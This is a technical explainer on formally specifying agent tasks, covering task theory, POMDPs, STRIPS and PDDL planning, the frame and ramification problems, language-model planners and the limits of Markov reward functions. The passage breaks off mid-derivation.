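# Formal specification of tasks for agents: goals, observable variables, transition rules and constraints

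## What has to be stated before a task is fully specified?

A formal specification of a task states what an agent must bring about, in what surroundings and within what limits, precisely enough for a machine to check whether a given run succeeded. An agent here is anything that reads part of its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a warehouse robot or a program that books flights. Planning software needs a specification to compute a course of action, and a learning system needs one as the standard for its training. Without one, nobody can compare two agents fairly or prove that either will behave correctly.

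Formal task specifications are written mainly in automated planning, control engineering and reinforcement learning (training an agent by numerical reward). These fields use different notations, but a specification in any of them has to state much the same things: which variables describe the surroundings and by what rules they change, which of them the agent can read and which it can set, what counts as success, and what deadline, budget or margin of error applies. Everyday instructions leave most of this to common sense. "Do the dishes" names only an end state, and Belenchia (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, observes that the same words describe an entirely different job in space, without gravity.

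### Worlds, bodies and goals

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues proposed a vocabulary for these parts in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016). They complained that AI researchers pick tasks case by case and cannot relate a score on one to a score on another, whereas an aircraft engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means. Their outline covers physical tasks and starts from the world, which they write as an ordered list of five components, W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩.

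V is the set of variables, which includes everything that can hold a value or change. F contains the dynamics functions, more commonly called transition rules, which turn the state at one moment into the state a moment later. S₀ is the initial state. D gives the values each variable may take, called its domain, and R is a possibly empty set of invariant relations, which are conditions that hold in every state of the world. In a closed world D and R add nothing, since F and S₀ already fix what can happen. They matter when something outside the description, such as an agent's controller, can change a variable at will. An environment consists of the variables in the world that bear on the task, with their domains and rules.

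A state assigns a value to every variable. People rarely know or care about every value, so Thórisson and colleagues work mostly with partial states, which cover only some of the variables and give each a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, "position between 9.9 and 10.1" is a partial state that represents every full state with a position in that range. They use bounds because sensors and actuators have limited resolution, so no instrument could confirm that a variable had reached an exact real number.

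An agent consists of a controller, which makes decisions, and a body. The theory deliberately excludes the controller so that the description of a task does not depend on who performs it. It includes the body, defined as B = ⟨V_S, V_A⟩, where V_S lists the variables the controller can read and V_A lists the variables it can set. Changing either list changes the task, even if everything else stays the same. For example, washing dishes by touch alone is harder than washing them by sight, even with the same dishes, sink and goal.

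A goal state is a partial state that the agent should reach, and a failure state is one that it should avoid. An atomic problem consists of an initial state, goal states and failure states. Compound problems combine atomic ones using "and", "or" and "not". A solution is a sequence of actions whose path visits every goal state and no failure state. A problem becomes a task when somebody assigns it to an agent. The assignment includes how the agent learns about the problem, which may be from a full description in advance, from hints, or only from a signal it receives when it reaches certain states. Two agents given the same problem therefore have different tasks if they learn about it in different ways.

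Textbooks usually separate goals of achievement (get the room to 20 degrees) from goals of maintenance (keep it there). *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2015) kept that division, defining a task as either transforming a state into a goal state or maintaining a goal state against disturbance. A year later, the same group merged the two on physical grounds. Nobody can detect a state that lasts no time at all, so every achievement includes a short period of maintenance, and the two kinds of goal differ only in how long the state must hold relative to the length of the whole task. A specification of the form "reach X" is therefore incomplete until it states how long X must hold.

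Time and energy belong in every specification for a similar reason. Any action, perception or deliberation uses some of both, so omitting them from a model amounts to assuming an infinite supply. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, sometimes include these limits in the definition of "task". In LessWrong's entry on *task goal*, a "task" is a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because more effort always yields a better result. It also has no goal state in the 2016 sense, because there is no set of states at which the agent would be finished.

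### A driving task, worked through

Thórisson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a vehicle on a frictionless surface. At time 0 it stands at position 2 with velocity 0, mass 2 and 10 units of energy. The agent controls one thing, the power at which the engine burns fuel, anywhere from 0 to 10. The goal has three clauses: position above 10, time below 5, energy above 0. Four rules carry the world forward by a small time step δ:

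- time rises by δ;
- energy falls by δ × power;
- position rises by δ × velocity (and cannot drop below 0);
- the square of the velocity rises by 2δ × power ÷ mass.

The last rule is conservation of energy. All the energy from the fuel the engine burns becomes kinetic energy, so with a mass of 2, the square of the velocity equals the energy used so far.

Neither of the two plans analysed in the paper completes the task as written. Running at full power is fastest, at 2.863 seconds, but it empties the tank after 1 second and the vehicle coasts the rest of the way. The vehicle arrives with exactly 0 energy, and the goal requires more than 0. The frugal plan uses 0.15 joules per second and leaves 8.52 joules in the tank, but it takes 9.865 seconds, nearly twice the deadline.

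Other plans do, and the rules are simple enough to find them by hand. The calculation that follows is added here and is not in the 2016 paper. Suppose the agent holds the power at a constant value P. After t seconds it has spent P × t, so its velocity is √(Pt), and summing the velocity over time gives a distance of ⅔ × √P × t^(3/2). The vehicle has 8 units to cover. Setting the distance equal to 8 and solving for t gives

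t = ∛(144 / P), and energy used = P × t = ∛(144 × P²).

The deadline of 5 seconds requires 144 / P to be less than 125, so P must exceed about 1.15. The budget of 10 requires 144 × P² to be less than 1,000, so P must stay below about 2.64. Every constant setting between those two values meets all three clauses. So do some plans that vary the power, such as a burst slightly shorter than the one described in the paper.

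| Plan | Time at position 10 | Energy left | Clause violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 10 until the tank is empty, then coast | 2.863 s | 0 | energy |
| Constant power 0.15 | 9.865 s | 8.52 J | time |
| Constant power 2 | 4.16 s | 1.68 J | none |
| Power 10 for 0.9 s, then coast | 2.97 s | 1.00 J | none |

A driver who picked a constant setting at random between 0 and 10 would succeed about 15 percent of the time. Thórisson and colleagues suggest using this kind of ratio, of solutions to all possible action sequences, to place tasks on a common scale. Both the ratio and the goal count every success equally, so arriving in 2.97 seconds is no better than arriving in 4.16. A task designer who wants the faster run can add a utility function, which scores degrees of success. Alternatively, the paper suggests, the designer can assign extra tasks with tighter deadlines and tell the agent to complete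 as many as it can.

Even this small specification is incomplete, because none of its four rules stops the engine when the energy reaches 0. Taken literally, they let the agent hold full power all the way and pass position 10 after 2.43 seconds, with an energy of about −14. The paper's figure of 2.863 seconds depends on the assumption that an empty tank means no power, which is obvious to any reader but not stated in the text. It belongs in R, as an invariant relation that energy never falls below 0. The omission does no harm here, since the third clause of the goal rejects such a run anyway. If the goal had mentioned only position and time, the impossible plan would have counted as the best one.

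The body in this example is B = ⟨{position}, {power}⟩, so the agent can read only its position. At position 5 it may be moving at 1 unit per second or at 3, and the reading is the same. This is called partial observability, because the observation does not determine the state. The agent can work out some of the missing information. It can estimate its velocity from two successive positions, and if it knows it began with 10 units of energy, it can subtract what it has burned. If it did not know the starting amount, it could not work it out from any series of positions until the engine cut out. Two of the three clauses of the goal concern time and energy, which the body cannot read, so the agent cannot confirm its own success by observation alone.

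### What later work added

Belenchia, in a master's thesis that Thórisson co-supervised, represents tasks as causal diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables are labeled manipulatable, observable or goal. A sensor reading is a separate node from the thing it measures, so other variables can degrade the reading and change what the agent can observe during a run. The fixed lists of 2016 cannot represent such a change. The thesis also distinguishes the designer's view of a task from the agent's. The designer knows every variable, and whatever the designer writes down is true of the task by definition. The agent has only its readings, and later experience can overturn anything it concludes from them.

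This division of labour depends heavily on the designer's accuracy, and one of the thesis's own examples shows how easily a designer can make a mistake. In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Belenchia requires the pole's angle to stay within 12 radians of vertical, where the usual limit is 12 degrees. The transition rules in the same example wrap the angle into the range from −π to π, or about 3.14 radians either way, so an agent that let the pole fall would still meet the requirement.

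*About the Intricacy of Tasks* (Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues, 2021) adds a measure called intricacy, which depends only on the physical properties of the task and its environment. A task's difficulty, by contrast, also depends on what a given learner already knows. In an example of Belenchia's, a light turns on when three switches are in the right combination, which takes at most eight tries to find. Adding 997 switches that are connected to nothing doesn't change the intricacy, because the same causal links lead to the goal, but a newcomer would have to search for much longer.

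Thórisson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the kind of task theory they wanted "does not exist yet", and Belenchia repeated the point five years later. So far, task theory consists of a careful list of a task's parts and several candidate measures. These are enough to check a specification for omissions, but not to compare two arbitrary tasks.

### The same parts as a Markov decision process

Most technical work uses an older and simpler formalism, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached the present state. Whether this condition holds depends on which variables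 the author includes in the state. The driving task satisfies it if the state includes velocity, but not if position is the only state variable, because the next position also depends on how fast the vehicle is already moving.

The partially observable version, usually shortened to POMDP, adds a set of observations and a rule that links them to states. In the notation of Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, with the symbol for the particular environment left out, the two rules are

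s′ ~ p(· | s, a) and o ~ p(· | s),

where s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state, o the observation, and "~" means "drawn at random from the distribution". The sequence of states and actions that one run produces is a trajectory. The agent itself has only the history, its own past observations and actions, and a policy is the rule that takes this history and the task to a choice of action, or to a probability for each action. If the agent can read the whole state and knows the environment, it can ignore the history and act on the present state alone.

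| Part | Task theory (2016) | Decision process | Driving task |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | values for all variables in V | s | time, energy, position, velocity, power, mass |
| Transition rule | F | p(s′ given s, a) | the four update rules |
| Action | setting a variable in V_A | a | power from 0 to 10 |
| Observation | reading the variables in V_S | o, drawn from p(o given s) | position |
| Goal | goal and failure states | reward | position above 10 |
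| Constraint | bounds inside the goal state | extra state variables, or a separate budget | time below 5, energy above 0 |

The POMDP came out of operations research, the mathematics of logistics and scheduling. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) presented it to AI researchers as a formal basis for planning, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) developed the case. The 1994 paper assumes a complete model of the environment and reports that the existing solution methods were highly inefficient even with such a model.

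Part of the cost comes from what the agent has to keep track of. Since it cannot read the state, it maintains a belief state, a probability for every state it might be in given its history. Zhu describes the update in two steps. The agent first pushes its old belief through the transition rule, which says where each possible state would lead under the action just taken. It then reweights the result by how likely each state makes the new observation:

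new belief in s′ ∝ p(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s,

with the sum running over all the old states s. The sign "∝" means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the driving task, a first reading of position 5 leaves a spread of possible velocities. A second reading of 5.25 a tenth of a second later removes nearly all of them except those around 2.5. Both steps need the transition and observation rules as inputs, so an agent that lacks them cannot carry out the update.

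The Markov decision process separates the environment from the task less clearly than the 2016 scheme does. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, criticizes the fact that researchers often write the environment's dynamics and the learning objective as one object, which makes it awkward to set a new task in the same environment. One remedy, used in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), is to describe the environment as a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without reward or discount factor (the rate at which later rewards lose weight), and state goals separately as conditions on trajectories. Thórisson and colleagues' 2015 paper on task environments used a similar layout. Its 21-line sample file lists the starting values and dynamics of a small grid world under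 separate headings, then the end conditions and rewards under two more, and finally the agent's observations and controls. Changing one line delays the agent's view of its own position by one step, which makes the task partially observable without changing its goal.

Work on language-model agents has adopted the same formalism but leaves the goal informal. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) defines a task as a POMDP without the reward, plus an initial state and a goal specification, which is an instruction or question in ordinary language. Some instructions translate directly into goal states, such as an order to place a green triangle west of a red circle. Others only constrain the goal states. For example, an agent told to play a playlist long enough for today's workout has to find out how long the workout is before it knows which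 states would count. Hartmann and Koller also describe the stopping rule. In most of these environments the agent must declare that it has finished, while in some the environment ends the run as soon as the goal holds, so the agent does not have to recognise success.

### Three ways to fill in a missing part

When the environment's rules, the goal and the policy are defined separately, any one of them can be the unknown. Richens and colleagues arrange the resulting problems as a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, usually as a reward function, from a policy and a model. The third problem is to recover the model from a policy and its goals.

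The driving task shows what can be inferred in each direction. A planner who knows the four rules and the three clauses can work out a range of acceptable power settings. An observer who knows the rules and watches the agent hold the power at 2 sees it pass position 10 after 4.16 seconds. That run fits the actual goal, but it fits a target at position 9 or a deadline of 6 seconds equally well, and one run shows only a small part of a policy. Now suppose the observer knows the goal but not the mass, which is part of the environment. For a mass m the travel time becomes ∛(72 × m / P). If the agent is competent and has chosen a constant power of 2, the observer can infer only that the mass is below about 3.47, since anything heavier would miss the deadline.

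Richens and colleagues note that observers can determine a reward function completely only if they know the best policy in several environments, and that determining the transition rules likewise requires policies for several goals. They prove that, given policies for several goals, a sufficiently capable agent's policy approximately determines the transition rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this theorem to agents that act stochastically and see only part of the state.

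## How do planning languages describe goals, actions and effects?

Once an author has supplied the transition rules, the initial state and the goal, a program called a planner searches for actions that lead from the initial state to the goal. The rules are hard to write because of their size. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 possible states. A full table for flipping one switch would need an entry for every state, although the flip changes only one bulb. Planning languages replace the table with a short description of each action that lists only the facts it needs and the facts it changes.

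### STRIPS

Most planning languages descend from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program meant for a robot that had to find its way around and rearrange objects. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) set out the design in a technical note titled *STRIPS*, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) published it under the same title. An action has a name with parameters, a precondition, and effects, which are divided into an add list of what becomes true and a delete list of what stops being true.

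The original program stored general logical formulas and used a theorem prover to check whether a precondition followed from them. Later work mostly uses a simpler version in which a state is just the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action a is applicable in state s if s contains all of its preconditions, and the next state is

s′ = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

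Applying an action removes the facts on its delete list from the state, then adds the facts on its add list. A goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them satisfies it, whatever else is true in that state. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each is applicable when its turn comes and the last one produces a goal state.

### A delivery task in PDDL

Drew McDermott released the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, in 1998, and it became the standard format for exchanging planning problems. It keeps the STRIPS idea and divides the text into two files. The domain file describes the kinds of object and the actions, and the problem file lists particular objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain can serve many problems. Here is a domain for vans that carry parcels (names with a question mark are parameters):

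```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types van parcel place)
  (:predicates (van-at ?v - van ?x - place)
               (parcel-at ?p - parcel ?x - place)
               (in ?p - parcel ?v - van)
               (road ?x ?y - place))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?v - van ?x ?y - place)
    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?x) (road ?x ?y))
    :effect (and (van-at ?v ?y) (not (van-at ?v ?x))))
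  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x - place)
    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?x) (parcel-at ?p ?x))
    :effect (and (in ?p ?v) (not (parcel-at ?p ?x))))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x - place)
    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?x) (in ?p ?v))
    :effect (and (parcel-at ?p ?x) (not (in ?p ?v)))))
```

The effects marked "not" form the delete list. In the problem, a van at the depot has to fetch a box from a shop:

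```
(define (problem fetch-box)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects van1 - van  box - parcel  depot shop - place)
  (:init (van-at van1 depot) (parcel-at box shop)
         (road depot shop) (road shop depot))
  (:goal (parcel-at box depot)))
```

Only one action is applicable at the start, since the van can't load a box that is somewhere else. The shortest plan has four steps. The two road facts hold throughout, so the table leaves them out.

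| Action | Deleted | Added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | van at depot, box at shop |
| drive van1 depot shop | van at depot | van at shop | van at shop, box at shop |
| load box van1 shop | box at shop | box in van | van at shop, box in van |
| drive van1 shop depot | van at shop | van at depot | van at depot, box in van |
| unload box van1 depot | box in van | box at depot | van at depot, box at depot |

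The problem file lists the road twice, once in each direction, because a missing fact counts as false. Without the second entry, the van could reach the shop but never come back, and the problem would have no solution. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) points out that people writing problem files have to list both directions of every symmetric relation.

### The frame problem

When the van drives to the shop, the box stays where it is. This follows automatically from the update rule, but in ordinary logic the author must state it as a premise. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered this problem in 1969, when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in a conversation. The proof only worked once they added the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the directory.

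The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example, in which one formula gives an object's colour after painting and another gives its position after moving. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The two formulas don't rule out that moving the object changed its colour, so it doesn't follow that the object is still blue. An author can add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. The frame problem is how to avoid writing them all.

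In STRIPS, Nilsson and Fikes adopted the convention that an action leaves a fact unchanged if the fact is on neither the action's add list nor its delete list. They were reacting to an earlier system by Cordell Green, which needed an explicit axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves and might have to apply it again after every step. STRIPS uses logic only to answer questions about a single state, and computes the next state with a procedure outside the logic.

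Building the same default into logic took much longer. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that it isn't enough to prefer the account of events with the fewest exceptions to the rule that things stay as they are. In their counterexample, now known as the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a person. In the intended account, the person dies. In another, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person survives. Each account has one exception, so counting exceptions doesn't settle which is right.

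Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 starts from the facts instead of the actions. For each fact, the author lists everything that can make it true and everything that can make it false, and assumes that the lists are complete. A single successor-state axiom then covers the fact:

F holds after action a ⟺ a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example of a breakable object. The object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. The axiom omits actions that don't affect whether the object is broken, such as painting, lifting and opening doors. Each fact has one axiom, however many actions the domain has.

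Because these axioms are ordinary logic, they also support proofs that work backwards from a later state to an earlier one. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a switch that someone toggles twice. "Up after two toggles" reduces to "not up after one toggle", which reduces to "up at the start". This proof covers every initial state, whereas a STRIPS trace like the one in the table covers only the state it began with.

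### Effects that nobody listed

The default fails when an action has consequences that its author did not list. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. The delivery domain has the same problem, because `drive` changes only the van's location even though any parcel inside moves with it. The domain uses a common workaround in which `load` deletes the parcel's own location, so no location fact goes out of date during the journey.

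That trick can cause problems when someone adds a constraint later. Suppose the new rule says that the box must never be in a certain street, and it is written as a condition on `parcel-at`. The van can then carry the box down that street without breaking the rule, because `parcel-at` is false for every place while the box is in the van.

The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects without listing them under every action. In an example that Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues discuss, a light is on only if two switches are both up or both down. Plain STRIPS cannot state that law, so the modeler has to include the light in the effects of every action that moves a switch.

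The usual repair is to separate basic facts, which actions change directly, from derived facts, which the planner recomputes from the basic ones after each step. Nilsson and Fikes already had a version of it in 1970. Their program recorded which position facts supported a conclusion such as "these two boxes are next to each other", so that it could discard the conclusion when a box moved. PDDL has had derived predicates since version 2.2, of 2004. One of them repairs the street rule:

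```
(:derived (located ?p - parcel ?x - place)
  (or (parcel-at ?p ?x)
      (exists (?v - van) (and (in ?p ?v) (van-at ?v ?x)))))
```

Reiter's axioms have the same weakness as STRIPS, because a general law connecting several facts can imply effects that the specification's writer did not list. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) gives the example of a power plant. Under one law, if the power supply and the pump are both working and the pump is on, water enters a container called the header. When an operator turns on the pump, any one of three further changes satisfies the law: water enters the header, the power supply fails, or the pump fails. Again, preferring fewer changes does not favor the first outcome. McIlraith reads the law in one direction only, from cause to effect, and gives a procedure that compiles such laws into successor-state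 axioms. The procedure works only if the facts do not depend on one another in a circle.

Preconditions raise a similar difficulty, called the qualification problem. The `drive` action requires a road, but a real van also needs fuel, a driver and four inflated tyres, and the list could always be extended. The driving task discussed earlier had such a gap, since no rule stopped the engine when the tank was empty. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues regard this mainly as a modelling problem rather than a language problem, because any description leaves out part of the physical world.

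### Numbers, durations, preferences and chance

In plain STRIPS, facts are true or false, actions take no time, and each action has one certain outcome. Later languages relaxed these limits one at a time, mostly for new rounds of the International Planning Competition.

| Language | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL 2.1 (2002) | numbers | `(decrease (fuel ?v) (distance ?x ?y))` |
| PDDL 2.1 (2002) | durations | `:duration (= ?duration (/ (distance ?x ?y) (speed ?v)))` |
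| PDDL 3 (2006) | constraints on the trajectory | `(:constraints (at-most-once (van-at van1 shop)))` |
| PDDL 3 (2006) | preferences | `(preference home (van-at van1 depot))` |
| PPDDL (2004) | chance | `(probabilistic 0.9 (van-at ?v ?y) 0.1 (stuck ?v))` |
| RDDL (2011) | chance and partial observability | `running'(?v) = if (start(?v) ^ ~running(?v)) then Bernoulli(0.9) else running(?v);` |

Fox and Long, who designed PDDL 2.1, also let a problem file specify a metric, such as total fuel, for comparing successful plans. They allowed numbers only as properties of objects, never as arguments of actions, so that the planner always chooses among finitely many actions. The earlier driving task therefore does not fit directly, because its agent can pick any power between 0 and 10. An author would have to define a fixed set of power settings, or separate actions that raise and lower the power.

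The treatment of time in the planning language PDDL2.1 was controversial. An action with a duration can have conditions that must hold at its start, at its end or throughout, but it can have effects only at its start or end. *The Case for Durative Actions* (2011), a commentary on the language, calls this notion of action limited and "somewhat begrudging". An author who wants an effect halfway through must split the action into smaller ones, and the planner then has to do extra work to connect them.

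PDDL 3 extended goals from the final state to the whole run. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, distinguish strong constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, from soft ones, which affect only a plan's quality. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* notes that the constraints correspond to a class of formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on whole runs. Problem writers can attach a penalty to each soft constraint. In an example from Planning.wiki, failing to visit London before Glasgow adds a penalty of 10, and failing to end with the lorry at the depot adds 5. If a planner can't satisfy both and the plans are otherwise equal, the better plan visits London before Glasgow and leaves the lorry away from the depot.

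PPDDL lets an action have several possible effects, each with a probability, and with rewards it can describe a Markov decision process. RDDL replaces the add and delete lists with a formula for each variable's next value, much like a successor-state axiom with chance added. The clause `else running(?v)` in the table keeps an engine's state unchanged, so in RDDL the modeler writes out the default that STRIPS applies automatically.

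### The price of expressiveness

Even plain STRIPS problems can be very hard. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a propositional planning problem (one whose facts are either true or false) has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it. An efficient algorithm for all STRIPS problems would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently, and most complexity theorists expect no such algorithm exists.

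One sign of the difficulty is that a problem described on a single page can require an extremely long plan. For example, suppose 20 switches in a row all start off. A switch can be turned on only when all those before it are on, and turning it on turns all of those off. The switches act as a binary counter, so getting them all on takes 2²⁰ − 1 steps, or 1,048,575.

Memory is less of an obstacle, because a program can decide whether a plan exists without storing it. The program guesses a state halfway through the plan and checks each half in the same way, reusing the first half's memory for the second. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so about n halvings suffice, and the program stores only one state for each. For 100 facts this is roughly 10,000 bits, although the shortest plan could have more than 10³⁰ steps. Conversely, Bylander showed that STRIPS facts can represent the contents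 of a computer's limited memory, and STRIPS actions can represent the steps of its program.

These are worst cases, and many domains are far easier. In the delivery domain, if roads connect all the places in both directions, one van can fetch the parcels one at a time.

Adding numeric variables makes planning undecidable in general, as Malte Helmert proved in 2002. This means no algorithm can always stop and correctly report whether a plan exists. Two counters that actions can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough to simulate any computer program, so such an algorithm could also determine whether any program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. A planner that tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. Helmert also identified restricted kinds of numeric planning that remain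 decidable.

### Language models as planners

Classical planners search systematically through states. A language model given the same two files writes a plan as text, and until recently such plans were mostly wrong. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that this has changed. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld problems, which involve restacking blocks, had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, a common earlier test.

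Each model received the domain and problem files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The program VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which does not affect classical planners.

| Planner or model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
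|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals hide large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best classical planner solved 31. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The language models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times. One of GPT-5's correct plans, for an elevator problem, had 1,729 steps.

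Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that, despite the random names, it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so it could have drawn on similar problems from its training. But recognition explains little of its score. The model lost seven problems overall in the four domains it recognised and seven in the other four.

The limit a test sets on output length also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used as many as 65,536 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on a problem with random names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) caps the whole output at 2,048 tokens in its tests on Blocksworld, Blocksworld with disguised names, and a logistics domain. At around ten tokens per action, a plan of about 200 steps would fill that limit and leave no room for reasoning, so failures on long problems under this cap are weak evidence of what a model could do without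 it.

Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a model could find some valid plan. Classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest one. They also often solve a problem within seconds on a single processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised chips. A model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, so a checker like VAL is still needed.

*GenePlan* (2026) instead uses a language model to evolve a program that solves any problem in a given domain, so the model does its work once per domain rather than once per problem. The test covered 240 problems in eight domains. Each result was scored as the cost of the best plan divided by the cost of the plan found, with 0 for a failure. The evolved programs averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the classical planner Fast Downward with 30 minutes per problem. Without meaningful names, the model struggled to write working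 programs.

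## Which goals can be written as a reward function?

A planning goal sorts runs into successes and failures, whereas a reward function scores every step. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step. They are popular largely because they make computation easy. Abel and Ho point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that they suit dynamic programming, which works out how good a state is from the states that can follow it. The drawback is that some tasks cannot be written as Markov rewards.

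### Return, discount and value

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60 percent as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its average return from the starting state, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

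Suppose the driving task gives a reward of 1 when the vehicle passes position 10 within its limits, and then ends. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 per second, the 2.97-second run has a discounted return of 0.86 and the 4.16-second run has a discounted return of 0.81. Both runs satisfy the original goal equally, so the discount has added a preference for speed. Setting γ to 1 removes this preference.

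Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Nobody can test the hypothesis without first deciding what a goal is. Abel and Ho treat a reward function as an expression in a language and the resulting ranking of policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

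### Tasks as sets and orderings

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. They consider three things that Alice's task could be:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy has a lower value;
- an ordering of policies, for example from excellent to dangerous, which their values should match;
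- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which their returns should match.

If the task were just to follow one policy, Alice could easily write a reward function for it by giving Bob a reward of 1 whenever he does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. But as Skalse and Abate note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. For example, a designer would much rather have an agent that stands still than one that walks into a fire, even though both fail to reach the goal.

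Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task has instances that no Markov reward expresses.

### Two tasks without a Markov reward

One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's square. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose the agent may start on any square, and some reward makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal. Then moving left and moving up are both optimal on every square, so an agent that zigzags between them also earns the maximum reward, even though it breaks the rule.

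If the agent always starts on the same square in the middle of the grid, a reward function can penalize zigzags by favoring leftward moves along the row to the left of that square, upward moves along the column above it, and so on. This reward function still fails the formal test, because policies that differ only on squares the agent never reaches have equal values, and only some of those policies are in the acceptable set.

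The other example doesn't depend on unreachable states. It is modelled on the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In a concrete version, an inspector visits sites A and B in turn, starting at A, and runs test 1 or test 2 on each visit. The task is to use a different test at each site. Policy 12 uses test 1 at A and test 2 at B, and V₁₂ is its value. The good policies are 12 and 21, and the bad ones are 11 and 22.

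The choice of test has no effect on where the inspector goes next, so every policy visits the sites equally often. Let d(A) and d(B) be the total discounted visits to each site. With γ = 0.9 they are about 5.26 and 4.74. The value of a policy is the reward it earns at each site, weighted by the visits:

V₁₂ = d(A) R(A,1) + d(B) R(B,2)

V₂₁ = d(A) R(A,2) + d(B) R(B,1)

V₁₁ = d(A) R(A,1) + d(B) R(B,1)

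V₂₂ = d(A) R(A,2) + d(B) R(B,2)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

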